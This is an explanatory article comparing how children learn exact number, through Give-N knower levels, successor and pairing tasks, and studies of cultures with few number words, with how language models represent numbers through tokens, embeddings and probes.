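# Whether neural networks acquire abstract concepts the way children acquire number

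## What it means to have a concept of number

Number concepts are the ideas people use to think about exact quantities, such as five or thirty-six. Psychologists have studied how children acquire them since Jean Piaget's work in the mid-twentieth century, and few abstract ideas have a better-documented development in individuals. A three-year-old can often recite the words from "one" to "ten" correctly but, when asked for five pennies, may hand over a fistful without counting. Carey (2004), in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, takes this as a sign that the child knows the list of words but does not yet know what most of them mean.

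A child can know the number words but clearly not understand the numbers they name. Developers train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mainly to predict the next piece of a text, yet it learns to add. Its correct answers alone don't show what inside it represents the numbers, if anything does. Comparing the child with the model requires some agreement about what it means to have a concept of number.

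### What an exact whole number requires

An integer concept is an internal representation of an exact whole number. The word "five" and the digit 5 are names for the number, and a learner can know the name without having the concept. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, gives a good reason to define the concept separately from the words. Everybody learns number words from other people, so defining the concept as mastery of the words assumes that it is learned, and no experiment could then show otherwise. Defining the concept as getting sums right would create a similar problem in research on networks, because any calculator would then have the concept.

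What makes the concept exact? Mathematicians have two standard ways of pinning down the whole numbers, and psychologists have borrowed both.

One way is the successor function, the rule that every whole number n is followed by another, n + 1. Informally, there is always a next number, and it is always exactly one more. Richard Dedekind and Giuseppe Peano made this precise in the 1880s with a short set of axioms. Written with S(n) for the successor of n, they are:

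- The natural numbers include 0.
- For each natural number n there is a next one, S(n), and it belongs to the natural numbers too.
- Nothing comes before 0: there is no n for which S(n) = 0.
- Different numbers have different successors: if S(m) = S(n), then m = n.
- If something is true of 0, and its being true of a number always makes it true of the next, then it is true of every natural number.

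On this account, the number 3 is S(S(S(0))), the result of starting at 0 and stepping three times. A count list that stops at "ten" breaks the second axiom. A clock face breaks the third, since the hand returns to where it started. The list "one, two, three, four, five, three, four, five" breaks the fourth, because "three" follows both "two" and "five". The last axiom, mathematical induction, excludes any number that can't be reached from 0 in steps of one.

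The other way is Hume's principle: two sets have the same number exactly when their members can be paired off one to one. Someone laying a table can check that there are as many forks as plates by putting one fork beside each plate, without knowing how many there are of either. In the notation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic* uses, with #F for "the number of Fs",

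#F = #G if and only if F ≈ G,

where F ≈ G means that some relation R links each F to exactly one G, and each G to exactly one F. On the table, F is "plate", G is "fork" and R is "has beside it". Add a sixth plate to five plates and five forks and no such relation exists, however anyone rearranges the cutlery.

The letters F and G stand for kinds of thing, which matters because a heap of matter has no number until somebody decides what to count. Gottlob Frege, the German logician who built his account of arithmetic on the principle, pointed out that the same body of soldiers is 1 army, 5 divisions, 25 regiments or 24,000 people.

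Frege also showed, in effect, that the Dedekind–Peano axioms follow from Hume's principle, given a strong enough logic. Izard, Pica and colleagues (2008), in *Exact Equality and Successor Function*, accordingly treat exact equality and succession as two routes to the same mathematical object. But logical equivalence doesn't show the order in which people learn ideas, and Izard and colleagues caution that a learner might still acquire the two separately, from different sources, and join them later.

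A learner also doesn't have to acquire the numbers in order. In *Origins of numbers*, Dehaene, Sablé-Meyer and Ciccione (2025) argue that people represent exact numbers as compact expressions made from addition and multiplication. On their view, 36 could be (3 × 10) + 6, or 6 × 6, and a person could have the concept of 20 before that of 19. They still require each number to have a precise value distinct from every other. Different accounts share this minimum, which is demanding because a representation that confuses 36 with 37 does not meet it.

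### Reciting, estimating and counting

People use the word "counting" for at least three abilities. One is reciting, which means producing the number words in order and requires no objects. *Counting, Cardinality and Conservation in Autistic Children* (2026) compares a typical two-year-old's list of number words to a memorised rhyme, fluent but without numerical meaning.

People can estimate number without using words. Carey suggests tapping a finger 28 times as fast as possible while thinking "the" at each tap to block counting. Over many attempts the average is about 28, but single attempts range from perhaps 14 to 40. With a target of 4, people usually tap 4 times and occasionally 3 or 5.

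Counting, strictly defined, means matching number words to objects according to rules. Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel set out five such rules in 1978, and *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* highlights three of them: each item gets exactly one word, the words always come in the same order, and the last word gives the number of items in the set. A child can follow the first two rules without understanding the third. In *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood*, Silver, Elliott and colleagues (2026) describe a girl who counts her three crackers correctly but gives her father all three when he asks for two.

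A child who can count out five pennies on request may understand why the procedure works, or may only have learned another routine that pleases adults. Carey and Barner (2019), in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, list this among the field's open questions. They suggest tests that are harder to pass by routine alone, such as whether a child who knows that one set has "six" will apply "six" to any other set that matches it one to one.

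### What infants start with

Infants respond to quantity before they have any number words. Feigenson, Dehaene and Spelke (2004), in *Core systems of number*, attributed this to two separate systems, both shared with other animals.

The approximate number system, which Carey and Barner call the analog number system, is the ability to sense roughly how many things there are, with error that grows in proportion to the number. It obeys Weber's law, so the ease of telling two quantities apart depends on their ratio, not their difference. Telling 8 dots from 16 is as easy as telling 10 from 20, but telling 8 from 12 is harder.

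One common model explains this by placing numbers on a logarithmic scale and adding the same amount of noise everywhere. The distance from 8 to 16 is then log 16 − log 8 = log 2, or about 0.69 in natural logarithms, and the distance from 10 to 20 is the same. The distance from 8 to 12 is only about 0.41, and from 36 to 37 it is about 0.03, which is much smaller than the noise. A rival model, which spaces the numbers evenly and lets the noise grow with their size, makes much the same predictions.

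Parallel individuation, by contrast, is the ability to keep track of up to three or four separate objects at once, each with its own mental symbol. An infant who watches three boxes disappear behind a screen holds in mind something like "box, box, box". The system is exact within this range, and the infant can tell that a box is missing just by pairing symbols with objects.

Neither system amounts to integer concepts as defined above. The approximate system uses magnitudes that can take any value in a continuous range. Izard and colleagues point out that a value on such a scale has no nearest neighbour, and therefore no successor. Two magnitudes can count as equal only by being close enough. Pairing off can't establish that they are equal, because it matches individual things and a magnitude contains none. Parallel individuation does represent individuals, but only up to three or four. It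 also has no symbol for three itself, and represents three boxes with a separate symbol for each box.

Feigenson and colleagues concluded that children must construct exact integers from these beginnings, but researchers dispute how they do it. Carey proposed that children use a process called bootstrapping, in which they first learn the number words as an ordered list with little meaning and later give it meaning by analogy with small sets. Others, including Gelman and Gallistel, held that infants start with more, and are born with principles that generate the natural numbers.

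### The number 36 inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. It takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them according to the weights, applies some simple non-linear operations, and outputs other numbers. Everything the network has learned is stored in the values of its weights.

Text must be converted into numbers before a language model can process it. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each one an identification number. Some models have a single token for "36", and others split it into "3" and "6". The identification number only marks the token's position in the vocabulary. If, for example, 36 were entry 2,029 and 37 were entry 1,988, no one could tell from those entry numbers that 37 comes right after 36.

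The network looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers (a vector), often thousands of entries long, that represents the token. Researchers also use the term for the vector that represents a longer digit string or an image. Before training, the entries are random, so the vector for 36 is no closer to the vector for 37 than to that for "teapot", and in this respect the network starts with less than an infant does.

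The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. The 36 in "she took the number 36" and the 36 in "half of 72 is 36" start with the same embedding but have different vectors a few layers later. After the last layer, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

Training adjusts the network's weights. Suppose the text runs "4 times 9 is 36", and the network, given the first four words, assigns 36 a probability of 0.02. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 3.9 here, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce it. If the probability were 0.9, the penalty would be only about 0.1. The program repeats this over a huge amount of text. The procedure includes no explicit instructions about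 succession or pairing off. Developers of current models also add later stages, such as rewarding correct solutions to mathematical problems, so a model's skill at arithmetic may not come only from predicting text.

To find out what the vector for 36 contains, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal vectors. To test for evenness, a researcher collects the vectors v of many numbers, holds back some of them, including 36, and uses the rest to find weights w and a constant b such that w·v + b is positive for even numbers and negative for odd ones. If the formula also sorts the held-back numbers correctly, the vectors carry information about evenness in a form that is easy to read. The probe alone doesn't show whether the network uses this information when it adds. Testing that requires an intervention, such as altering the vector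 and checking whether the answer changes.

### Four questions inside "the same way"

Carey divides any explanation of where a concept comes from into three parts: the representations that the learner begins with, the difference between those and the finished concept, and the mechanism that gets the learner across. When there are two learners to compare, it is useful to separate the path from the destination as well. "Networks acquire concepts the way children acquire number" then becomes four claims, any of which could be true without the others:

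- **Starting point.** Do both begin with the same resources, such as an approximate sense of quantity?
- **Order of steps.** Do both pass through the same partial stages, for example an exact "two" well before an exact "five"?
- **Learning mechanism.** Does the same kind of process move both from one stage to the next?
- **Final concept.** Do both end up with representations that have the same structure and support the same inferences?

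The mathematics shows that learners can reach the same concept of number in different ways. One could reach exact number by pairing objects off and another by stepping along a list, and both would arrive at the same integers. Two learners might also give identical answers but represent numbers quite differently. Some language models, for example, encode a number partly by its place in repeating cycles, such as its last digit. The last digit alone doesn't distinguish 36 from 46, so a model of this kind has to combine several such components.

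A shared order of steps is also weaker evidence than it looks. Dehaene and colleagues note that in Western languages the frequency of a number word falls roughly as 1/n², with exceptions for round numbers, so "two" should appear about a quarter as often as "one", and "three" about a ninth as often. Almost any learner that needs repeated examples would master the words in that order, whatever its mechanism.

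No single kind of evidence can decide the whole comparison between networks and children. Studies of infants provide evidence about what children start with, and studies that follow children over months provide evidence about the order in which they learn. Studies of people whose languages have few number words can test whether the learning mechanism needs a count list. Researchers can probe a trained model to study its final representations, but to learn how those arose, they need copies of the model saved at intervals during training. With small networks, experimenters can control both the initial weights and the training examples. If such a network learns to count, its ingredients were enough for that task, but children may use different ones.

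## Experiments on how children learn number words

Most of what psychologists know about the order in which children learn exact numbers comes from the Give-N task, in which an experimenter asks a child for a certain number of objects and records how many the child gives. Schaeffer and colleagues used a version of it in 1974, and Karen Wynn refined it in studies published in 1990 and 1992. It has since become the standard measure of early number knowledge. *Thirty Years of the Give-N Task* (Wege, Bourque and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers use it.

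### How the Give-N task works

*How counting represents number* (Sarnecka and Carey, 2008) describes a fairly typical version of the task. It tested 73 English-speaking children aged between 2 years 10 months and 4 years 3 months. Each child faced a dinosaur puppet, a plate and 15 small plastic lemons. The experimenter asked for one lemon, then for three. After that, each request was one higher if the last response was correct and one lower if it was wrong. The experimenter checked each response ("Is that three?"), and a child who said no could try again. Testing continued until the child had succeeded at least twice with some number and failed at least twice with the next.

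To get credit for a number, a child needs at least twice as many successes as failures. Handing over two lemons when the puppet asked for another number counts as a failure for "two", because otherwise a child who always handed over two lemons would appear to know the word. Suppose a child correctly gives two lemons three times, but also gives two when asked for "four" and again when asked for "five". The child has three successes and two failures, so gets no credit for "two".

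A child's knower level is the highest number for which the child earns credit. Sarnecka and Carey asked for no more than six, and they alternated between "five" and "six" at the top of the range because children in early testing had often produced five lemons just by grabbing a handful.

### One word at a time

Wynn found that children learn the first number words separately and in order. At first, a child asked for some number of objects may give one every time, or a handful every time. The child then becomes a one-knower, who gives one object for "one" and two or more for any other number word. Some months later the child becomes a two-knower, who gives two for "two" but still grabs an arbitrary number for "three". The three-knower level comes next. Sarnecka (2014) points out in *On the relation between grammatical number and cardinal numbers in development* that Wynn never asked for four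 objects and so could not have found four-knowers. Later studies did find some, but they are fairly rare. In one set of studies with 87 children, 20% were three-knowers and only 7% were four-knowers, which suggests that children don't stay at the four-knower level for long.

Researchers call all these children subset-knowers, because they know the exact meanings of only some of the number words they can recite. After taking months to learn each small number, a child becomes able to count out sets of five, six and more at about the same time. The child is then a cardinal-principle knower, who can count out a set of any size within the range of number words they know.

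Most English-speaking children become one-knowers between the ages of two and a half and three. According to Carey and Barner, American children from middle-class families become cardinal-principle knowers at about three and a half to four. Condry and Spelke (2008) report in *The Development of Language and Abstract Concepts* that Wynn's sequence took about 18 months. English-speaking children spend many months as one-knowers, much longer than as two-knowers or three-knowers, partly because of English grammar. Children also vary a good deal. Sarnecka and Carey's youngest cardinal-principle knower was 2 years 11 months old, and their oldest two-knower had turned four.

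This is very slow for children who otherwise learn words quickly. Condry and Spelke compare it with a well-known experiment in which children learned a new colour word in a single session by hearing an adult contrast it with a colour they knew. A two-knower says "three" every time she counts and hears adults use it daily, but still takes months to learn what it means.

Direct teaching does little to speed this up. In *Introducing Mr. Three* (2024), researchers trained children who were not yet three-knowers to pick out sets of three, and some could do so under certain conditions. When 129 of the children retook the Give-N task afterwards, only eight qualified as three-knowers or better. Eighty-seven stayed at the same level, 18 went up and 24 went down, which is roughly the amount of change that repeating the test produces without training.

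Poor recitation doesn't explain the subset-knowers' errors, since 71 of Sarnecka and Carey's 73 children could recite the numbers to ten, and most could also point to ten objects one by one as they counted. The subset-knowers lacked the idea of using this skill to fill a request. Only 16% of them ever counted aloud during the Give-N task, compared with 67% of the cardinal-principle knowers. Even telling children to count doesn't help much. When Le Corre and colleagues told two-knowers that a puppet had wanted three toys and asked them to count and fix the set, the children couldn't do it.

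Subset-knowers can nonetheless sound as if they understand. Sarnecka and Carey counted aloud a row of pictures that the child could not see, then asked how many there were. Cardinal-principle knowers repeated the last word of the count on 96% of trials, but two-knowers also did so on 64%. Most children were right on both trials or wrong on both, so they probably either knew the rule of repeating the last word or did not. A two-knower can use that rule to answer "seven" correctly without being able to hand over three lemons. A test that asks only for the last word of a count will therefore overestimate what a learner knows.

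### What new counters still don't know

Sarnecka and Carey used what they called the unit task to test whether children who can count out six lemons also understand the successor function. The experimenter put four toy frogs in a box, told the child there were four, closed the lid and had the child repeat the number. Then the experimenter added one or two more frogs and asked, "Now is it five, or six?" A child who knows that each added frog moves the total to the next number word can answer without seeing inside the box.

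Only the cardinal-principle knowers did better than chance. The two-knowers and three-knowers had scored about 80% in a warm-up that started with a single frog, so they could follow the question, but they failed when the box started with four or five. Four-knowers failed too, although they succeeded at a related task that required only knowing that adding objects means moving forward in the count list and removing them means moving back. Sarnecka and Carey concluded that a subset-knower becomes a cardinal-principle knower by working out how the count list implements the successor function.

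Later work has made that conclusion hard to defend. Schneider, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) note in *Do children use language structure to discover the recursive rules of counting?* that the successful group averaged only about 66%, where guessing gives 50%. Many individual counters appeared to fail completely. Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012) also found that many cardinal-principle knowers lacked the successor function, and that those who had it tended to be strong counters.

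Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2017) extended the unit task to larger numbers. American children could not apply the "one more" rule to the largest numbers they could count to until about age five and a half. At around the same age, they began to say that numbers never end. The best predictor of success was how high a child could count. Children therefore learn that every number has a successor one to two years after they learn to count out a set.

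In between, children seem to know the successors of some numbers but not the general rule stated in the second Dedekind–Peano axiom. Schneider, Pankonin and colleagues (2021), in *Starting small*, found that children could infer that adding one to "five" gives "six" but not that adding one to "twenty-five" gives "twenty-six", even when they could recite both words in order.

Knowing which number word comes next is a separate skill from knowing how many things the word refers to. Sullivan, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Preschoolers Use Rules to Represent Their Count List?*, told 86 children aged three to six about a made-up language in which the number after "nine" is "mobi", and asked questions such as what comes after "mobi-seven". The children were right on 42.5% of trials with invented words and on 47.1% with English ones. They could not have memorised the invented sequence, so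 many of them were using a rule to build number words. But the task involved no objects, so a child could answer "mobi-eight" without realising that it means one more thing than "mobi-seven".

Children also lack Hume's principle, the pairing-off rule, at first. Frydman and Bryant asked children to share 15 sweets equally among three recipients. The children then counted one share, and the experimenter asked how many sweets each of the other recipients had. Most five-year-olds succeeded, but four-year-olds failed, even though they were old enough to be cardinal-principle knowers.

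Sarnecka and Wright lined up two sets item by item so that children could see the pairing, then told them how many were in one set and asked about the other. Cardinal-principle knowers did better than chance, but subset-knowers did not. An earlier experiment by Sarnecka and Susan Gelman suggests that subset-knowers fail because they can see whether two sets match but don't use this to decide which number word applies. Three-year-olds in that experiment correctly judged whether two sets were equal, but whether they then called the second set "five" or "six" did not depend on that judgement.

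Cardinal-principle knowers passed the task with the lined-up sets, but the four-year-olds failed the one with the shared sweets, possibly because they had to remember that they had dealt the sweets out evenly, whereas children can see that lined-up sets match. Carey and Barner take both results as evidence that children connect pairing, equality and number words only after they have learned to count out sets.

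### The "ten" experiment and the approximate number system

These results describe what children can do at each point but don't show where children's first number-word meanings come from. Each number word may be a label for a magnitude in the approximate number system. A child would then learn "three" by hearing it with sets that feel like about three, much as children learn "warm".

If so, a child who has learned "one" to "four" has done the same thing four times and should expect it to work again. Carey and colleagues tested this with 60 young cardinal-principle knowers, in a study that Carey and Barner review. The researchers showed each child pairs of pictures, one with ten animals and the other with 3, 5, 7, 15, 20 or 30, and taught the child which picture was "ten". All the children learned this for the training pictures.

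The test then used new animals in new arrangements, with the same ratios as in training. The children had to pick the picture with "ten" again, and chance was 50%:

| Number of animals in the other picture | Children's correct choices |
|---|---|
| 7 | 40% |
| 15 | 52% |
| 20 | 52% |
| 30 | 50% |

Children of this age can easily see that 30 animals are more than 10. They already knew the word "ten" and had just practiced applying it. Yet what they learned did not carry over, so they had probably learned something about the particular pictures.

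The children did no better than chance at rejecting either 7 or 30. If they had linked "ten" even loosely to an approximate magnitude, they should have found 30 much easier to reject, because 10 is about three times as far from 30 as from 7 on the logarithmic scale described earlier.

Other results are consistent with this. Condry and Spelke tested three-year-olds who could recite to at least eight but did not understand the larger number words. The children could not tell whether "eight" better described a set of eight objects or a set of four, although even infants can tell quantities apart at a ratio of two to one. When researchers ask subset-knowers to estimate the size of sets of up to ten objects, their answers are accurate up to about three or four and random beyond that. About half of new cardinal-principle knowers show the same pattern.

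Condry and Spelke also tested the idea that children are born understanding exact number and only need to learn which word goes with which quantity. They compare such a child to an adult who looks at a jar of 371 marbles. The adult can't tell 371 from 372 by eye, but knows that stirring the marbles doesn't change the number and that adding one does. The three-year-olds did not reason this way about "eight". They did not reliably keep using the word after the experimenter rearranged the objects, or stop using it after the experimenter added one, doubled the set or halved it. They did know that a set of eight was not also "four", and that "eight" was more than "two". Five-year-olds in an earlier study by Lipton and Spelke reasoned correctly about "eighty", though they couldn't yet count that far.

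Stanislas Dehaene and Manuela Piazza, among others, have defended the approximate account. In their view, preschoolers' sense of quantity is too coarse to distinguish 5 from 6, so a child could have links for the larger words, but imprecise ones. As the sense sharpens with age, the links would become more exact, and the child would pass the Give-N test for more words. Carey and Barner list Odic and colleagues (2015) among the researchers who assume that such links give number words their first meanings.

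The best evidence on this side comes from a longitudinal study by van Marle and colleagues, which Silver and colleagues describe. Children's scores on approximate number tasks predicted when they would learn the cardinal principle, but their scores on tasks with small sets of objects did not. Silver and colleagues themselves gave 143 children a pointing task ("Which has four ducks?"). The odds of a correct answer were about 3.6 times higher when the two pictures differed by a large ratio, as expected if children use the approximate system. The odds were also about 5.2 times higher when both numbers were small. Silver and colleagues conclude that children draw on both systems found in infants.

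The effect of ratio in the pointing task shows that children use their approximate sense when choosing between pictures, but not that this sense gave the words their meanings. A child who knows exactly what "three" means will still find three frogs easier to pick out next to six frogs than next to four. The "ten" experiment is a more direct test, and its result counts against the approximate account, at least as an explanation of how children at this age extend number words. A defender of that account could reply that a brief training session is too short, since children need months to learn "two". Children do eventually link number words to approximate quantities. According to Carey and Barner, they have these links for individual words up to about "six" between the ages of five and seven, which is late if the links gave those words their meanings.

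### How separate the stages are

Wege, Bourque and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the knower levels: that a child either knows a number word or doesn't, that children learn the small number words one at a time and in order, and that their understanding of counting changes when they learn the cardinal principle. Recent studies have qualified each assumption.

Children often know a little about the next number word or two beyond their knower level. In Silver and colleagues' pointing task, children were right on 88% of trials that included a number within their level. When the smaller number was one or two above their level, they were right on 57%, slightly but significantly better than chance. When it was higher still, they were right on 51%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. A two-knower may thus have some idea of "three" or "four" but apparently none of "nine", so the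 levels are less sharply divided but still ordered.

Some children who can give five objects when asked may not yet understand the cardinal principle. Krajcsi and Fintor (2023) found children who could give five objects but failed with six or seven. A study that treated giving five as proof of the principle would wrongly classify these children as understanding it.

A larger dispute is whether the final step is a single insight. On Carey's account, children grasp the cardinal principle and the successor function together, so subset-knowers should lack the successor function even for small numbers. Wege, Gilmore and Inglis (2025), in *Children's Early Understanding of the Successor Function*, tested this with 40 children aged three and four. In the usual task, a three-knower might stop when the objects on the plate look like three. To avoid this, the researchers had children take blocks from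 a cloth bag one at a time and drop them into a closed bin, so that they never saw the whole set and had to build it by adding one.

All the subset-knowers except one four-knower could do this up to their usual level. A two-knower, for example, could put two blocks in the bin. Three of the 21 cardinal-principle knowers succeeded up to four but failed with six. Wege, Gilmore and Inglis conclude that children learn about adding one alongside the first number words, and extend the idea later with practice.

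The experiment weakens the idea of a single leap, but its results also have more modest explanations. Parallel individuation lets children keep track of up to three or four hidden objects, and infants can do this without any notion of a successor. A three-knower could update a mental image of the blocks and stop when it matched "three". Wege, Gilmore and Inglis accept that their data can't rule this out. Some of the counters' failures may also have been slips. One of the three said "five" twice while counting and put in seven blocks.

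The strongest evidence that something does change at the last step comes from bilingual children. *The Development of Subitizing in Bilingual Children* (Marchand, Schoener and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Wagner and colleagues of children who spoke English and either French or Spanish. Subset-knowers were at different levels in their two languages about two-thirds of the time. A child could be a two-knower in one language and a one-knower in the other, even if they could recite well past "two" in both. But children who were cardinal-principle knowers in one language generally were in the other too. The small number words thus behave like vocabulary, which children have to learn separately in each language, while using counting to produce a set behaves like a general idea.

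Marchand and colleagues showed dots for one second to 66 bilingual children who had learned the cardinal principle in both languages. The children were still better at naming small numbers of dots in the language in which they could count higher. So learning the cardinal principle did not make their knowledge of words for small numbers equal in the two languages.

On balance, the evidence supports a real but limited change in which children start to use counting to produce sets, a skill that carries over between languages and across numbers. Their understanding of what adding one does, and of what pairing off the items in two sets shows about their sizes, grows more gradually, both before and after this change.

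### What Give-N can measure

The Give-N task measures whether a child can produce a set of a given size on request. It separates subset-knowers from cardinal-principle knowers fairly reliably, but exact levels are less stable, so a child who is a two-knower one day may be a three-knower on another. Leaving out the follow-up question ("Is that three?") lowers some children's scores, and changing the type of object can too. Researchers also use different criteria for cardinal-principle knowers, with some requiring children to produce sets of up to four, others up to six and others up to ten.

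The task can't show whether a child who counts out six lemons understands the procedure or is only following a routine. The scoring rule also hides differences in how well children know a word, since two correct responses out of three earn the same credit as three out of three. Comparing a child with any other learner therefore requires several tests.

The table below lists the main milestones in order, with the tests that established them. The ages come mainly from English-speaking children in the United States, and children elsewhere may reach the milestones earlier or later. For "two", "three" and "four", the table gives the average age of the children Sarnecka and Carey found at that level, which is somewhat later than the age at which children first reach it.

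| Age | What the child can do | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after 2 | Recite the number words to about "ten" | Counting aloud | Carey and Barner, 2019 |
| 2½ to 3 | Give one object for "one", and more than one for other number words | Give-N | Sarnecka and Carey, 2008 |
| 3 years 3 months (average) | Give exactly two | Give-N | Sarnecka and Carey, 2008 |
| 3 years 5 months (average) | Give exactly three | Give-N | Sarnecka and Carey, 2008 |
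| 3 years 7 months (average) | Give exactly four, a level that not all studies find | Give-N | Sarnecka and Carey, 2008 |
| 3½ to 4 | Count out a set of any size within the known number words | Give-N | Carey and Barner, 2019 |
| From 3½ to 4, with many failures | Infer that one more than "four" is "five" | Unit task | Sarnecka and Carey, 2008 |
| About 5 | Count one of several equal shares and know the number in the others | Sharing sweets | Frydman and Bryant, in Carey and Barner, 2019 |
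| About 5½ | Apply the "one more" rule to the largest known numbers, and say that numbers never end | Unit task and questions about infinity | Cheung, Rubenson and Barner, 2017, in Schneider and colleagues, 2020 |

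## What happens when number words are missing or different

Most children who learn to count also go to preschool, hear a lot of speech and see adults handle money, so studies of them can't easily show how much of the number concept comes from language. Researchers therefore use natural experiments. Some people speak languages with no words for exact numbers, and some deaf people have no conventional language or get access to one years late. These cases are also relevant to neural networks, because a model trained on text gets a lot of language and little else.

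### Matching objects without number words

The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people of the Brazilian Amazon, have three words for quantity. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) glosses them as "roughly one", "roughly two" and "many". In 2004 the psycholinguist Peter Gordon reported that Pirahã adults could remember and match two or three objects, but that their accuracy fell quickly when they had to remember five or more. He concluded that they did not represent exact quantities above three.

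Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) repeated and extended the tests in *Number as a cognitive technology*. The American Scholar's *A Language Without Exact Numbers* describes how six Pirahã speakers watched ten spools of thread appear one at a time and gave answers suggesting that the language has no exact number words, even for one. According to Hawks, in *Understanding numbers as cognitive technology*, the Pirahã had little trouble in the matching tests that followed when they could see both sets and compare them directly, but they had difficulty producing an exact match when the sets were large and they had to work from memory.

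Frank and his co-authors took this to mean that number words are a tool for keeping track of large exact quantities across time, places and senses such as sight and hearing, and that they do not change how people represent number. A companion experiment in *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) supports this account. It found that American adults performed much like the Pirahã when prevented from counting. Those Americans had exact number concepts, so failing to match a set from memory doesn't prove that someone lacks them.

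Success with visible sets is not conclusive either, since a person can match spools one to one without realising that the two sets are then equal in number. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* compares three Pirahã studies and concludes, contrary to Frank, that language plays a fundamental role in recognising exact quantities above three. Stanislas Dehaene and Elizabeth Spelke also doubted the 2008 results when they appeared, and Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* mentions that Spelke raised possible experimental biases.

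The Pirahã differ from Americans in much more than vocabulary. They do not keep track of their ages, use money, or measure things in units. They may have had little practice with exact quantities, or little reason to care about them.

### Adults who use money but have no count list

In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues looked for people who lacked number words but lived in a society that uses numbers widely. They tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29, who could not hear Spanish and had never learned a sign language. The four were homesigners, people who communicate with gestures they made up themselves. All of them had jobs, could identify notes and coins, and could judge which were worth more.

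The researchers compared them with four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school and two deaf users of American Sign Language. In the matching tasks, a participant might lay out as many poker chips as the experimenter had, or knock on the experimenter's fist as many times as the experimenter had knocked on theirs. In another task, participants saw a card for one or two seconds and reported how many items it showed.

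| Group | Matching one to three items | Matching more than three | Reporting more than three after a glimpse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 93% | 33% | 31% |
| Unschooled hearing adults | 100% | 91% | 34% |
| Users of American Sign Language | 100% | 94% | 50% |

The hearing adults and the signers counted whenever they could. When they had only a glimpse and no time to count, the hearing adults did about as badly as the homesigners. The homesigners' wrong answers clustered around the right number, as one would expect from the approximate number system. Since the hearing adults had not been to school either, lack of schooling can't explain why the homesigners did worse when there was time to count.

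The homesigners did know that a set has an exact number. In one test the experimenter put between 3 and 20 objects in a box, held up fingers for the number, and then stirred the objects, removed one, put it back, doubled the set or left it alone. The homesigners repeated the original gesture on 97% of trials where the number had not changed and on none where it had. Condry and Spelke's three-year-olds failed a similar test with the word "eight". In this respect the homesigners, with no count list, understood more about exact number than children who had one, though they were also adults with decades more experience of objects.

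The homesigners couldn't reliably find out which number a set had. When shown a row of chips, they could have placed one chip beside each, but they raised a finger for each chip and used the fingers to decide how many to lay out. With this method they were correct 61% of the time on larger sets, and their errors were of only one or two. None of them used their fingers to tally knocks, where a tally would have helped most. The knocks occupied their hands, but two participants still kept no tally when the experimenter tapped their toes instead. Spaepen and colleagues infer that the homesigners had not grasped Hume's principle, that two sets are equal in number if their items can be paired off one to one.

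The sample was small, with only four people, and homesigners lack a whole conventional language, not just number words. Spaepen and colleagues leave open whether the missing ingredient is a count list, some other part of language such as rules for combining expressions, or any stable set of symbols, including tally marks or an abacus.

### One people with different count ranges

The language of the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, has regular number words well past 40, but adults vary in how many they know. In *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) tested 30 adults. Half were low-counters, whose counting stopped between 6 and 20, and half could count past 40.

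The Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the "Cognitive Technology" of Number Words* describes a task in which the experimenter laid a row of pebbles on a table and the participant had to make a row with the same number. In parallel trials, the participant built the new row beside the first and could match the pebbles one by one. In orthogonal trials, the new row was at a right angle to the first, which made matching much harder. High-counters started with ten pebbles and low-counters with two fewer than their highest count. The number of pebbles went up after a correct answer and down after a wrong one.

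High-counters made no mistakes in the parallel trials, while low-counters were right on only 70% of those with more than five pebbles. In the orthogonal trials, high-counters became less accurate after 28 pebbles, and low-counters lost track between 7 and 11. Pitt and colleagues estimated the point at which each person switched from exact matching to approximation, and found that it fell at or below the highest number the person could count to. They call this unambiguous evidence that language enables large exact number concepts.

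The orthogonal trials don't establish that conclusion on their own. Someone who solves the task by counting will fail beyond the highest number word they know, whatever concepts they have, so the idea that words are a tool for memory predicts the same limit. That idea is harder to reconcile with the low-counters' errors in the parallel trials, which required no counting or memory. But people who count higher may have had more practice with exact quantities in trade or at school, and may take more care over them. *Procedures and principles of number* offers some evidence against schooling as the explanation, though practice remains possible. Among Tsimane' people who could count fully, the highest number they could reach predicted their understanding of counting principles, while neither age nor schooling reliably did.

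The Awetý language of Brazil has exactly twenty number words. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues found that 12 Awetý speakers matched sets of up to 20 almost as accurately as 12 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese, and the difference was not statistically reliable. Even when they had to reproduce a random series of knocks with wooden blocks, the Awetý speakers were right 87.5% of the time. The result is consistent with exact matching extending as far as the number words do, but nobody tested sets larger than 20, and all the participants spoke other languages too. The Awetý number words are also tied to a physical tally, as the word for ten means roughly "our hands are complete" and people looked at their fingers and toes as they counted.

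### Whether words create exact number or support it

Edward Gibson co-authored both the 2008 Pirahã study, which treats number words as an aid to memory, and the 2022 Tsimane' study, which treats them as making exact representation possible. In an MIT news release by Anne Trafton, Gibson says the symbols need not be words and could be fingers, as long as they represent the numbers independently.

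Evidence from Australia also suggests that number words are not the only route to exact number. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports that Indigenous children in the Northern Territory who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, which lack words for high exact numbers, did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. The Indigenous children relied on spatial strategies, which the Melbourne children rarely used.

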